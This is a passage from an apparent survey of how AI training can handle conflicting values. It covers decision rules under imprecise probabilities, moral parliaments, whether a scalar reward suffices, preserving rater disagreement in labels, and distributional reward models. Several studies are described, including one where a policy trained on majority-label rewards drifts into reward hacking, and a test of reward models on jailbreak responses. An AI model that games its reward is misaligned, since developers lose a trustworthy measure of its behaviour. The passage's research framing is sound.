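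Maxmin has a different weakness, because shifting one scale can change its choice. Adding 10 to every score on the second function gives A (10, 10), B (0, 20) and C (4, 14), and maxmin now selects A. Averaging still ranks the options the same way, because every average rises by 5. Averaging requires comparable units, while maxmin also requires comparable levels, so that a score of 4 means the same degree of satisfaction on both scales. Levi's rule and maximality need neither kind of comparability, but in this example they leave the agent with at least two answers.

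The Bradley–Terry model, which fits rewards to people's comparisons, leaves the level of the rewards undetermined and sets the size of the gaps between them by how consistently people choose. If developers fit a separate reward model to each of two groups, the group that chooses more consistently gets wider gaps. It therefore has more influence on the average of the two models' rewards, even if its members care no more about the outcome than the other group does.

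Rescaling each function to run from 0 to 1 would remove the accidental difference in units. But it would also give someone with a mild preference about fonts as much say as someone who needs medical information, so choosing to rescale is a value judgment too.

### Bad choices in sequence

An agent without a complete ranking can make several reasonable-looking choices that together leave it worse off. Someone who can't rank law against philosophy might leave a law job with a bonus to take a philosophy job, then leave the philosophy job to take the same law job without the bonus. Each swap seems permissible, but the person has lost the bonus and gained nothing.

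Elga makes a similar argument against sets of probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker offers someone two bets on tomorrow's weather, one immediately after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5.

If the probability of rain is p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and the second 25p − 10. The first is worth taking if p is below 60%, and the second if p is above 40%. Anyone with an exact probability will therefore take at least one. But someone whose probability is a range from 10% to 80% might refuse the first bet because rain could be 80% likely, then refuse the second because it could be only 10% likely, and so miss the certain $5 from taking both.

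Elga considers and rejects several repairs. People could bet according to the midpoint of their range, here 45%, but evidence too vague to justify an exact probability shouldn't justify an exact price for a bet. Refusing the first bet could narrow the range to probabilities that justify the refusal, but by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident that it will rain. People could also plan to take the second bet if they refuse the first. Elga objects that the second bet's payoffs are the same whether or not they took the first, so refusing the first shouldn't affect whether they may refuse the second.

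Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that maxmin survives this argument. Mahtani (2016) works through the reasoning in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If someone has accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees $5, while refusing it could mean an expected loss of $5, so they would accept. If they have refused the first, accepting the second could mean an expected loss of $7.50, so they would refuse again. Someone who foresees this is choosing between $5 and nothing, and takes both bets.

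One problem with this reply, which Elga notes, is that maxmin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Another is that the reply works only if the agent's decision rule settles the later choice. Under permissive rules such as Levi's, people can't predict what they will do about the second bet, so they might still refuse both. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities will bet unpredictably, which would make it harder for them to foresee their later choices, as maxmin requires.

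Other philosophers doubt that refusing both bets is always irrational. Chandler points out that Elga supports that claim only by appealing to intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that merely permit refusing both. They add that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that no goods are incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from two bets.

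The same trap exists for values. Suppose one change to a model would lower the first group of users' score by 10 points and raise the second group's by 15, and another change would do the reverse. A developer who rejects any change that harms either group will reject both, although together they would raise each group's score by 5 points. Judging the changes together avoids this without a common scale, because both groups benefit. Developers who take the minimum across groups for each response can miss such packages, but they can detect them by first averaging each group's scores over many prompts and then taking the minimum.

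### Parliaments of moral theories

People can also be unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. Kira has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours pork pie, which Kira would enjoy most; 30% in one that also counts vertebrates and favours linguine with clams; 10% in one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry; and 20% in one that forbids pork but allows either of the other dishes.

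Kira would choose the pork pie if she followed the most probable theory. She would choose the linguine if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, since it has a 50% chance of being so. Neither method considers how serious a mistake would be. A third method multiplies each theory's score for a dish by Kira's confidence in the theory and adds up the results. This takes the stakes into account, but it needs a common scale for theories that may have nothing in common. It is also vulnerable to extreme theories. A theory that says killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate Kira's decisions even if she thought it very unlikely.

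Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a majority therefore has a reason to make concessions to a minority. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes always wins, so that an unpopular option can't win by luck. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because none of the delegates would object to it strongly.

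The parliament counts delegates instead of comparing scores. Bargaining between delegates sometimes produces a compromise. In the A, B, C example, two equal delegations would each expect 5 points from a lottery between A and B, so delegates who maximise their expected score would refuse C, which gives each side only 4. Both would accept C if it scored (6, 6). Newberry and Ord argue that some forms of parliament could choose a compromise that no weighted sum would select, but a parliament would need different rules or more cautious delegates to choose C at (4, 4).

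A parliament can also go round in circles. Suppose three equally likely theories rank the dinners as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | Pie | Linguine | Curry |
| Second theory | Linguine | Curry | Pie |
| Third theory | Curry | Pie | Linguine |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer pie to linguine, two-thirds prefer linguine to curry, and two-thirds prefer curry to pie, so no meal wins a majority against both others. Voting on one pair at a time can also prevent delegates from conceding a minor issue in return for a major one. Negotiating over all of Kira's future decisions together would remove this problem, but nobody could do it.

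### Agents trained under two ethical theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built voting into the training of simple agents. The agents moved around a grid and faced versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. A utilitarian theory counted all harm equally, while a deontological theory counted only harm that the agent caused. In one version the agent had three options:

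| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing and let it hit X people | −X | 0 |

Under the first method, Nash voting, each theory had a budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the agent weighted the votes by its confidence in each theory. The theories learned to put all their votes on their preferred action, so the theory with more weight always won, and the agent ignored the obvious compromise of diverting the trolley. In a simpler version with only one dilemma, increasing the number of people at risk made no difference. The number began to matter when the agent expected a second dilemma with unknown stakes, because the theories could then benefit from saving votes.

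The second method, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary. It selected the compromise when the two theories had similar weight, and it responded to the number of people at risk. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories rejected, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The action scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. This made the utilitarian scores vary much more than the deontological ones, which weakened the utilitarian vote on the remaining options.

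Once the amounts of variation are fixed, variance voting is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the theories' scores. It could select the trolley compromise because some weighting makes that action best, but it could never select C in the earlier example. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores by hand for very small environments, so their experiments are better evidence about the voting rules than about how a language model would handle moral conflict.

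### Whether one reward can express every goal

In reinforcement learning, the claim that one scale is enough is called the reward hypothesis. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts this must deny that goals can involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

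David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its abilities. They acknowledged that agents can have several objectives but said a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They also preferred to treat maximising a scalar reward as the general problem, whose solution should cover special cases such as multiple objectives.

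Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the general case is a list of rewards, because a scalar is a list with one entry. They gave two main objections to scalars. A weighted sum can't select some compromises, such as C, whatever the weights. And an agent that sees only the total can't adapt quickly when its priorities change, whereas one that tracks each reward separately can learn in advance how to act under different priorities. They also pointed to animals, which have separate systems for hunger and pain that work on different timescales.

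The objection about compromises applies to weighted sums, but a scalar reward can take other forms. A developer could reward each answer with the lower of its two scores, which is still a single number and selects C. But this rule can't express every concern for the worse-off group. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time earns an average reward of 0, because one score is zero each time, even though each group receives 5 points on average, more than it would from C. The rule favors answers that are tolerable to both groups. Protecting each group's overall result requires averaging each group's scores first and then taking the minimum, and no scalar reward for individual answers can represent that goal in general.

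Bowling and colleagues state exactly when a scalar reward is sufficient. If preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a scalar reward can represent the goal, but it may have to depend on everything that has happened so far. If preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom about time, a reward that depends only on the latest step is enough. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same first step to two sequences of events may reduce the difference in value between them by a set factor, but it can't reverse the preference.

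*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) likewise proves that rewards without memory can't express some tasks. Suppose a writer may use British or American spelling but must not mix them. A reward that scores each word without considering earlier ones can't express this rule, because if it makes both spellings equally good everywhere, it makes mixtures equally good too. Letting the reward depend on earlier words solves the problem. Language-model training often scores the whole response, so it can already enforce consistent spelling within a response.

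Goals with limits are harder to express as a single reward. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety score is at least zero. A helpful but unsafe policy fails this requirement, so the developer prefers a less helpful one that passes. If the developer mixes each policy half and half with a very safe one, both mixtures may pass, and the developer may now prefer the mixture with the more helpful policy. That reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues place such goals outside their definition of rational preferences, but a developer could reasonably conclude that the definition is too narrow.

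Maximizing expected reward also doesn't encourage variety, since a mixture of answers never has a higher expected reward than the best answer alone. Training a policy to reproduce a 60/40 split requires an additional term, such as the KL penalty or Xiao and colleagues' reward for spreading probability.

### Ways to act without combining values

An agent must do something, and whatever it does will favour some values over others. This argument for aggregation doesn't depend on any axioms, but it doesn't show that the agent used a common scale. An agent that chooses answer A over answer B might weight one reward function more heavily than another, or it might consider both answers admissible and have picked one arbitrarily.

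Tossing a coin between A and B gives each group an expected score of 5, which is better for both than C. If a toss is allowed, all five rules in the earlier table reject C. Someone still has to choose the odds, but they could base them on the size of each group without comparing how much the members care. The toss is fair beforehand, but one group gets nothing each time. If one of the answers is dangerous, even a small chance of giving it may be unacceptable.

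The model can do better by giving A to the first group and B to the second. Each group then receives 10 points, and nobody has to weigh one group's satisfaction against the other's. This avoids aggregation only if the model knows what each person wants and each answer affects only the person who receives it. It can't settle whether to help someone who wants to harm a third party, because the decision also affects the third party.

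A model that doesn't know what a user wants can ask. For example, it could ask whether someone wants a cautious answer or a direct one before giving medical information. But questions take time, so the developer has to decide when the benefit justifies the interruption. Some users will also want things that other people have good reason to refuse.

Deferring to a person or waiting for more evidence usually only delays aggregation. A human check may settle a factual disagreement between two reward models, but if two groups want different rules for a shared system, the person consulted still has to choose. A model that declines to answer in the meantime may also leave everyone worse off than C would.

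Even so, delay can be useful. Ecoffet and Lehman showed that agents trained under many levels of confidence in each theory can respond to a change in those levels without retraining. Similarly, developers who keep the original scores for A, B and C can later correct the units, give a neglected group more weight or send different answers to different people. If they keep only the averages of 5, 5 and 4, they can't tell that A and B suit different groups.

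## Keeping disagreement in the training labels

Developers can only use disagreement in training if the labels contain it, because no later stage can recover what the labels leave out. Most labels don't contain it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that in the major public preference datasets, either one person judged each item or the publishers combined several people's judgments into one.

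### Six ways to label one response

Suppose three people rate the helpfulness of a response from 1 to 5 and give it 1, 4 and 5. A developer could turn these ratings into training data in six ways:

| Method | Resulting label | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1, 4 or 5, chosen at random because no rating has a majority | The other two ratings |
| Average, rounded | 3 | The split (and nobody chose 3) |
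| Agreed items only | None | The whole item |
| One random rater | 1, 4 or 5 | The other two ratings |
| Every rating kept | 1, 4 and 5, as three training examples | Nothing, if the data also record who gave each rating |
| Soft label | One-third each on 1, 4 and 5 | Who gave each rating, and how many people rated |

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of collective decision-making for AI, recommends soft labels especially where the right label depends on people's experiences. It also describes majority votes that give more weight to raters who seem reliable. If developers judge reliability by how often a rater agrees with the others, people with unusual views lose influence before the vote takes place.

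For comparisons, a soft label s is the share of raters who preferred response A to response B. If d is the reward for A minus the reward for B, the training algorithm minimises

−s · log σ(d) − (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(d))

The loss is lowest when the reward gap d equals ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of raters who prefer A. If two out of three raters prefer A, the best gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. A majority label sets s to 1, and then a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the reward model learns to be more confident than the votes justify. Keeping each vote as a separate example gives the same best gap as the soft label, but items with more raters count for more.

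Even if the data contain every rating, the reward model may be unable to represent them. If a model outputs one number and is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction for ratings of 1, 4 and 5 is their average, 3.33. Its best prediction would be the same for ratings of 3, 3 and 4, which are nearly unanimous.

### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously contained only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

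The researchers examined samples of these contested pairs and identified ten causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
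| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Many of these disagreements are easy to understand. In one, raters compared a 356-word response with a 53-word response to a user who asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not raters' errors.

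The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because the researchers assigned the causes themselves. When three of them classified the same new examples, their agreement was just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's last row covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed, but no row covers raters who were tired or misread the prompt. People may disagree about whether a long or a short response is better, but a careless rater might also have picked one at random.

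### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on either majority labels or all the individual labels. On new pairs, they measured each model's predicted probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave an average of 79% when raters agreed and 80% when they disagreed. Training on every label lowered these averages to 67% and 66%, so the model was less confident on both kinds of pair but no better at telling them apart.

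On HelpSteer2, the models were three or four percentage points less confident about contested pairs. But in both datasets, using a small reward gap to pick out contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. Models that predict the spread of ratings did better.

When most MultiPref raters called a pair a tie, the two models' average confidence was lower, at 66% and 58%. The reward gap therefore reflected how similar in quality the responses seemed, but not how divided people were about them. A policy trained on such rewards will favour one answer about as strongly on contested prompts as on agreed ones. AI judges also named a winner about equally often in contested and agreed MultiPref pairs, at 74% and 73%.

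Keeping disagreement in the labels may still reduce reward hacking. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on four datasets and found that neither was consistently more accurate. With a reward model trained on MultiPref, for example, accuracy on one standard test was 75.9% with majority labels and 71.7% with soft labels, while on another it was 57.1% with majority labels and 59.3% with soft labels. However, majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable.

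The researchers then used the MultiPref reward models to select responses from a 1-billion-parameter language model and to train it, and scored the results with a larger reward model. Best-of-N sampling gave similar results with both kinds of label. But when they trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation, the majority-label reward soon led to reward hacking and the quality score fell.

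This is direct evidence that labels affect reward hacking, although the measure of quality was a reward model. Some of the benefit may come from soft labels producing smaller gaps between rewards. Halving every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the KL coefficient β, so a developer with majority labels might get part of the same protection by raising β.

Few datasets have several raters per item, so some researchers have simulated the missing ones. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model to judge each pair of responses ten times. They trained a reward model to score the two responses far apart when the ten judgments agreed, and allowed closer scores when the judgments split. On questions with several valid answers, this raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of public preference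 from 0.572 to 0.626. On questions with one correct answer, the correlation stayed at about 0.80. The test had only 150 examples, and repeated judgments from one model may vary in ways that people's judgments don't.

### An experiment with five labelling methods

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested every method in the first table except soft labels. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. About three people rated each of the 1,761 items, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

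The researchers used the toxicity ratings to fine-tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of their responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score compared with no fine-tuning. The label counts are estimates based on the number of items and how often raters agreed.

| Method | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
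|---|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One random rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Agreed items only | 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer. But averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it removes disagreement by turning ratings of 1, 4 and 5 into a 3. Most of the advantage over majority voting therefore doesn't depend on keeping disagreement in the labels.

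Averaging still keeps some information from every rater, including how strongly each one felt. Majority voting loses much of this when three people use a five-point scale. If all three give different ratings, majority voting picks one at random, which may be why it did little better than choosing a random rater. In another of the team's experiments, which used every rater's ratings, reducing the scale from five points to two shrank the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. This also suggests that intensity matters, although the two-point version dropped neutral ratings as well.

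The amount of data could explain some of the other differences. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but they don't mention doing so when they compared labelling methods. Keeping every rating produced about three times as many labels as averaging, and about 20 times as many as keeping only agreed items. The poor result for agreed items may simply reflect a shortage of examples. A fairer comparison would include a model trained on an equally small random sample of all the items.

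A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that a model serves people with minority preferences. In this study, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower than women's, and models trained only on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained only on men's. A developer who went only by this score would discard the men's ratings, and with them the disagreement between men and women. To find out whether a labelling method helps a minority, researchers would need to ask people in that minority to judge the trained models' responses. The experiment didn't test for reward hacking either.

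### Keeping variation for its own sake

If averaging works as well as keeping every rating, performance alone gives developers little reason to keep them all. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that human variation deserves protection whether or not it improves a model, because it expresses the diversity of human values. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. The paper recommends recruiting raters who reflect the population and publishing each rater's labels.

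The paper compares this with a court that has to issue one ruling but also records the dissenting opinions. The comparison works well for datasets, since later researchers can return to the dissent and train a different model. Recording dissent does less for the dissenters, who get the same answers as before if the policy does not reflect their preferences.

The form of the question also affects how much disagreement appears. A rater who has to choose between two answers might have accepted either. *Hidden Consensus* examined this with 20 people in Malaysia, where ethnic and regional communities often see public questions differently. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged whether each of three responses was acceptable, and they could accept all of them or none.

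For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so keeping only the most accepted one would have discarded at least one other with majority support. One set of responses came first on 14 prompts, but most raters accepted its response on 73.

The 79% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because participants approved responses in 65% of all ratings. Random approval at that rate would still have given about 80% of the prompts two or more majority-approved responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a question about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted practical workplace advice. Two also accepted a different answer because it explained the tension between Malay's role in national identity and the way private companies communicate. A forced choice would have recorded one answer as the winner and the other as the loser. Separate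 ratings can identify an answer that satisfies both a majority and a minority, even if it is nobody's favourite.

### Careless answers and unclear questions

Ali and colleagues favour keeping every rating, but they first removed about a quarter of the people they had recruited for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same rating for every quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) favours much heavier cleaning. It treats conflicting labels as noise that can teach a reward model false patterns, and its estimates of the noise in public datasets range from very little to nearly 50%.

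Such estimates are hard to interpret because careless raters and evenly divided ones can produce the same labels. The paper also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, but we would expect thoughtful people to differ on those prompts.

The same rater can give very different scores to the same or similar text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a rater who scored one exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user says hello and the model offers to help. Another rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Some raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, so removing careless raters wouldn't solve the whole problem.

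The paper distinguishes four sources of a rating and recommends a different response to each. Developers should discard or give less weight to answers from people who have no real preference. If people form a preference on the spot, developers should improve the question and interpret the answers cautiously. If the task confuses people, developers should fix the task. Only stable preferences should go into methods designed to represent different values.

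When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm judgments, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistent answers don't simply cancel out. But someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict raters and remove a more permissive view along with the noise. The paper leaves open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

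To separate mistakes from real differences, developers can repeat an item, reword it or change the order of the responses, and see whether the person's answer changes. They can also ask raters for reasons. *EVADE* (2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset in which a second round of judgments checks whether each rater's explanation supports the label. Two people can then keep different labels if both explanations make sense. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical models to separate the effects of difficult items, individual bias and passing circumstances. It also provides a way to judge whether a task has one shared truth or different truths for different people.

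Simple rules for finding errors can be too strict. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives an example of real disagreement in which two raters agree on which response is better but differ on whether the other one is normal or bad. A method limited to such differences of degree would miss people who sincerely prefer opposite responses, and those disagreements matter most to a minority.

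Consistency tests also miss raters who understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Asking about the three qualities separately would show whether the raters disagree about the response or only about the meaning of the word.

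## Reward models that output a distribution

A developer who keeps all the raters' labels also needs a reward model that can represent them. A distributional reward model predicts a probability distribution over rewards for each response, so it can distinguish ratings of 1, 4 and 5 from ratings of 3, 3 and 4. Their averages are the same, but their standard deviations are about 1.7 and 0.5.

The prediction can take several forms:

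| Form | What the model predicts for each response | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | The centre and width of a bell curve | Comparisons |
| Categorical | A probability for each of several fixed rewards | Comparisons |
| Quantiles | The rewards below which 5%, 10% and so on of ratings fall | Ratings |
| Diffusion | Random draws that together trace out a shape | Ratings or comparisons |

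A bell curve fitted to ratings of 1, 4 and 5 peaks at their average, 3.33, although nobody gave a 3. The other three forms can have several peaks.

### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what they call hidden context, facts that influence people's judgments but never reach the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed.

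They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. The reward model learns to mark this information down. The data don't record anyone's income, so the developer can't see that the few who wanted the information needed it badly. (The researchers also proved that a standard reward model ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.)

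Their method assumes that each response has a range of utilities, which vary with the hidden context. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. As with the Bradley–Terry model, training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters often split over a certain kind of response, the model can predict a larger σ for it instead of a smaller gap between the means. The categorical version works the same way, but it spreads probability over a fixed set of utilities.

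In 2023 the researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They combined the halves without labeling them for the reward model. They then collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response, and the researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher.

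| Reward model | Judgments used in training | Preferred the harmful response | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by a low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
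| Categorical, scored by a low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile is the 1st percentile of the predicted reward distribution. In one jailbreak, the user asked for an article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean reward than the refusal, but also a wider spread because it was both helpful and harmful. Scoring by the low quantile therefore favoured the refusal.

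Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. Both versions preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did until the researchers switched to the low quantile. But the distributions showed that the data mixed two objectives. For the mean-and-variance model, r², the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves account for, was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined.

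This test favoured the method because the researchers had created the disagreement by mixing two sets of instructions. A developer who knew which instructions applied could train two reward models and choose how to combine them. The method is more useful when nobody has recorded the cause of the disagreement, for example when raters interpret the same instructions differently.

### Learning quantiles and whole shapes

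*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trained a model on ratings instead of comparisons. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty, the model predicts 19 quantiles from 5% to 95%. For the 5% quantile, for example, the loss penalises predicting too high 19 times as heavily as predicting too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is a value that only 5% of ratings fall below. A second network weights the attributes according to the prompt. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 90.8 for a similar model that predicted single numbers.

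Dorka did not train on several people's conflicting ratings of the same response, leaving that to future work. The predicted spread therefore came mostly from differences between the ratings of similar responses.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from image generation. During training, they add random noise to a real rating, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy rating and a language model's representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts with pure noise and removes some of it in each of ten steps, which leaves one plausible rating. Drawing 32 ratings this way shows the distribution's shape, which the researchers don't have to choose in advance. The draws run in parallel, so scoring takes only about 1.6 times as long as with an ordinary reward model.

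Comparisons contain no ratings to add noise to, so the researchers gave every winner a made-up score one point above the loser's, however clear or narrow the preference was. The version trained on ratings has more information to learn from, although 240,000 of its 569,000 examples came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback.

The researchers compared this second version's predictions with the individual human ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the predicted ratings would have to move to match the human ones. For helpfulness, it was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that always predicted the dataset's overall distribution. The diffusion model also did better than the baseline on two other measures. For correctness, its Wasserstein distance was lower than the baseline's (0.85 compared with 1.02), but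 it did slightly worse on the other two measures.

They also checked whether several peaks appeared where people were polarised:

| Human ratings of helpfulness | Share of predictions with several peaks |
|---|---|
| All within one point of each other | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

Predictions with several peaks are more common when people disagree, but they don't reliably show whether people disagree about a particular response. People's ratings were within one point of each other for about 57% of the responses in HelpSteer2. At the rates in the table, nearly half of the predictions with several peaks would be for responses on which people almost agreed. Some of these predictions may be correct, because three to five raters can agree by chance about a response that would divide a larger group.

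### Why comparisons cannot fix the spread

A more basic problem for a model that learns only from comparisons is that different reward distributions can predict the same preferences. Suppose 69% of raters prefer A to B. Under the bell-curve model, this fits a reward gap of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 1, because Φ(0.5) is about 69%. It also fits a gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 2. More comparisons of A and B would measure the 69% more precisely but wouldn't show which distribution is right.

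Fang and colleagues proved that the problem remains even with unlimited comparisons among many responses. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every mean.

Doubling all the means and standard deviations doesn't change the order of the responses, whether a developer ranks them by mean or by a low quantile. But it changes the policy, just as halving the KL coefficient β would. It also changes which responses exceed a fixed limit, which matters if the developer consults a person whenever the standard deviation is above 1. If a dataset compares each response with only one other, the model can also offset a larger gap between means with a larger spread, by a different amount for each pair.

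The researchers' solution is to add two "anchors", which are labels for whether a response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar at 1, and A and B have equal spreads:

| | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean reward of B | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of each response | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Combined standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
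| Raters who prefer A to B | 69% | 69% |
| Raters for whom A clears the low bar | 76% | 76% |
| Raters for whom A clears the high bar | 24% | 50% |

The low bar alone can't distinguish the two cases, because stretching the whole distribution around that bar leaves the same share above it. The high bar separates them. If t₁ and t₂ are the two bars, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the shares that clear them, then

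σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + σ · z₁

In the narrow case z₁ is 0.71 and z₂ is −0.71, so σ is 0.71 and μ is 0.5. In the wide case z₂ is 0, so σ is 1.41 and μ is 1.

This calculation needs the share of people for whom a response clears each bar, which existing datasets rarely contain. Fang and colleagues got their anchors from AI models instead. An existing reward model or an AI judge gave each response one score, and the researchers set the bars so that a quarter of the scores fell below the low bar and a quarter above the high one. In a simulation with anchors drawn from the true distribution, their method recovered both the means and the spreads. With real data, the anchors come from one AI model's score for each response, so they can't directly show how widely people's opinions vary.

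The anchors did improve accuracy on one test, RewardBench. A mean-and-variance model trained without anchors on comparisons from MultiPref, the dataset with four raters per pair, scored 73.2%. Anchors from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised this to 80.4%, and those from the existing reward model raised it to 82.1%. But that reward model itself scored 93.1%, so some of the gain may have come from copying a better model. The researchers did not test an ordinary reward model with the same extra labels, which would have separated the effect of copying from the benefit of anchoring itself.

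Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, as a result, even unlimited comparisons can't always show which response has the higher average utility when there is hidden context. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about anonymous preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work that calls for richer feedback than a choice between two responses.

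### What the spread mixes together

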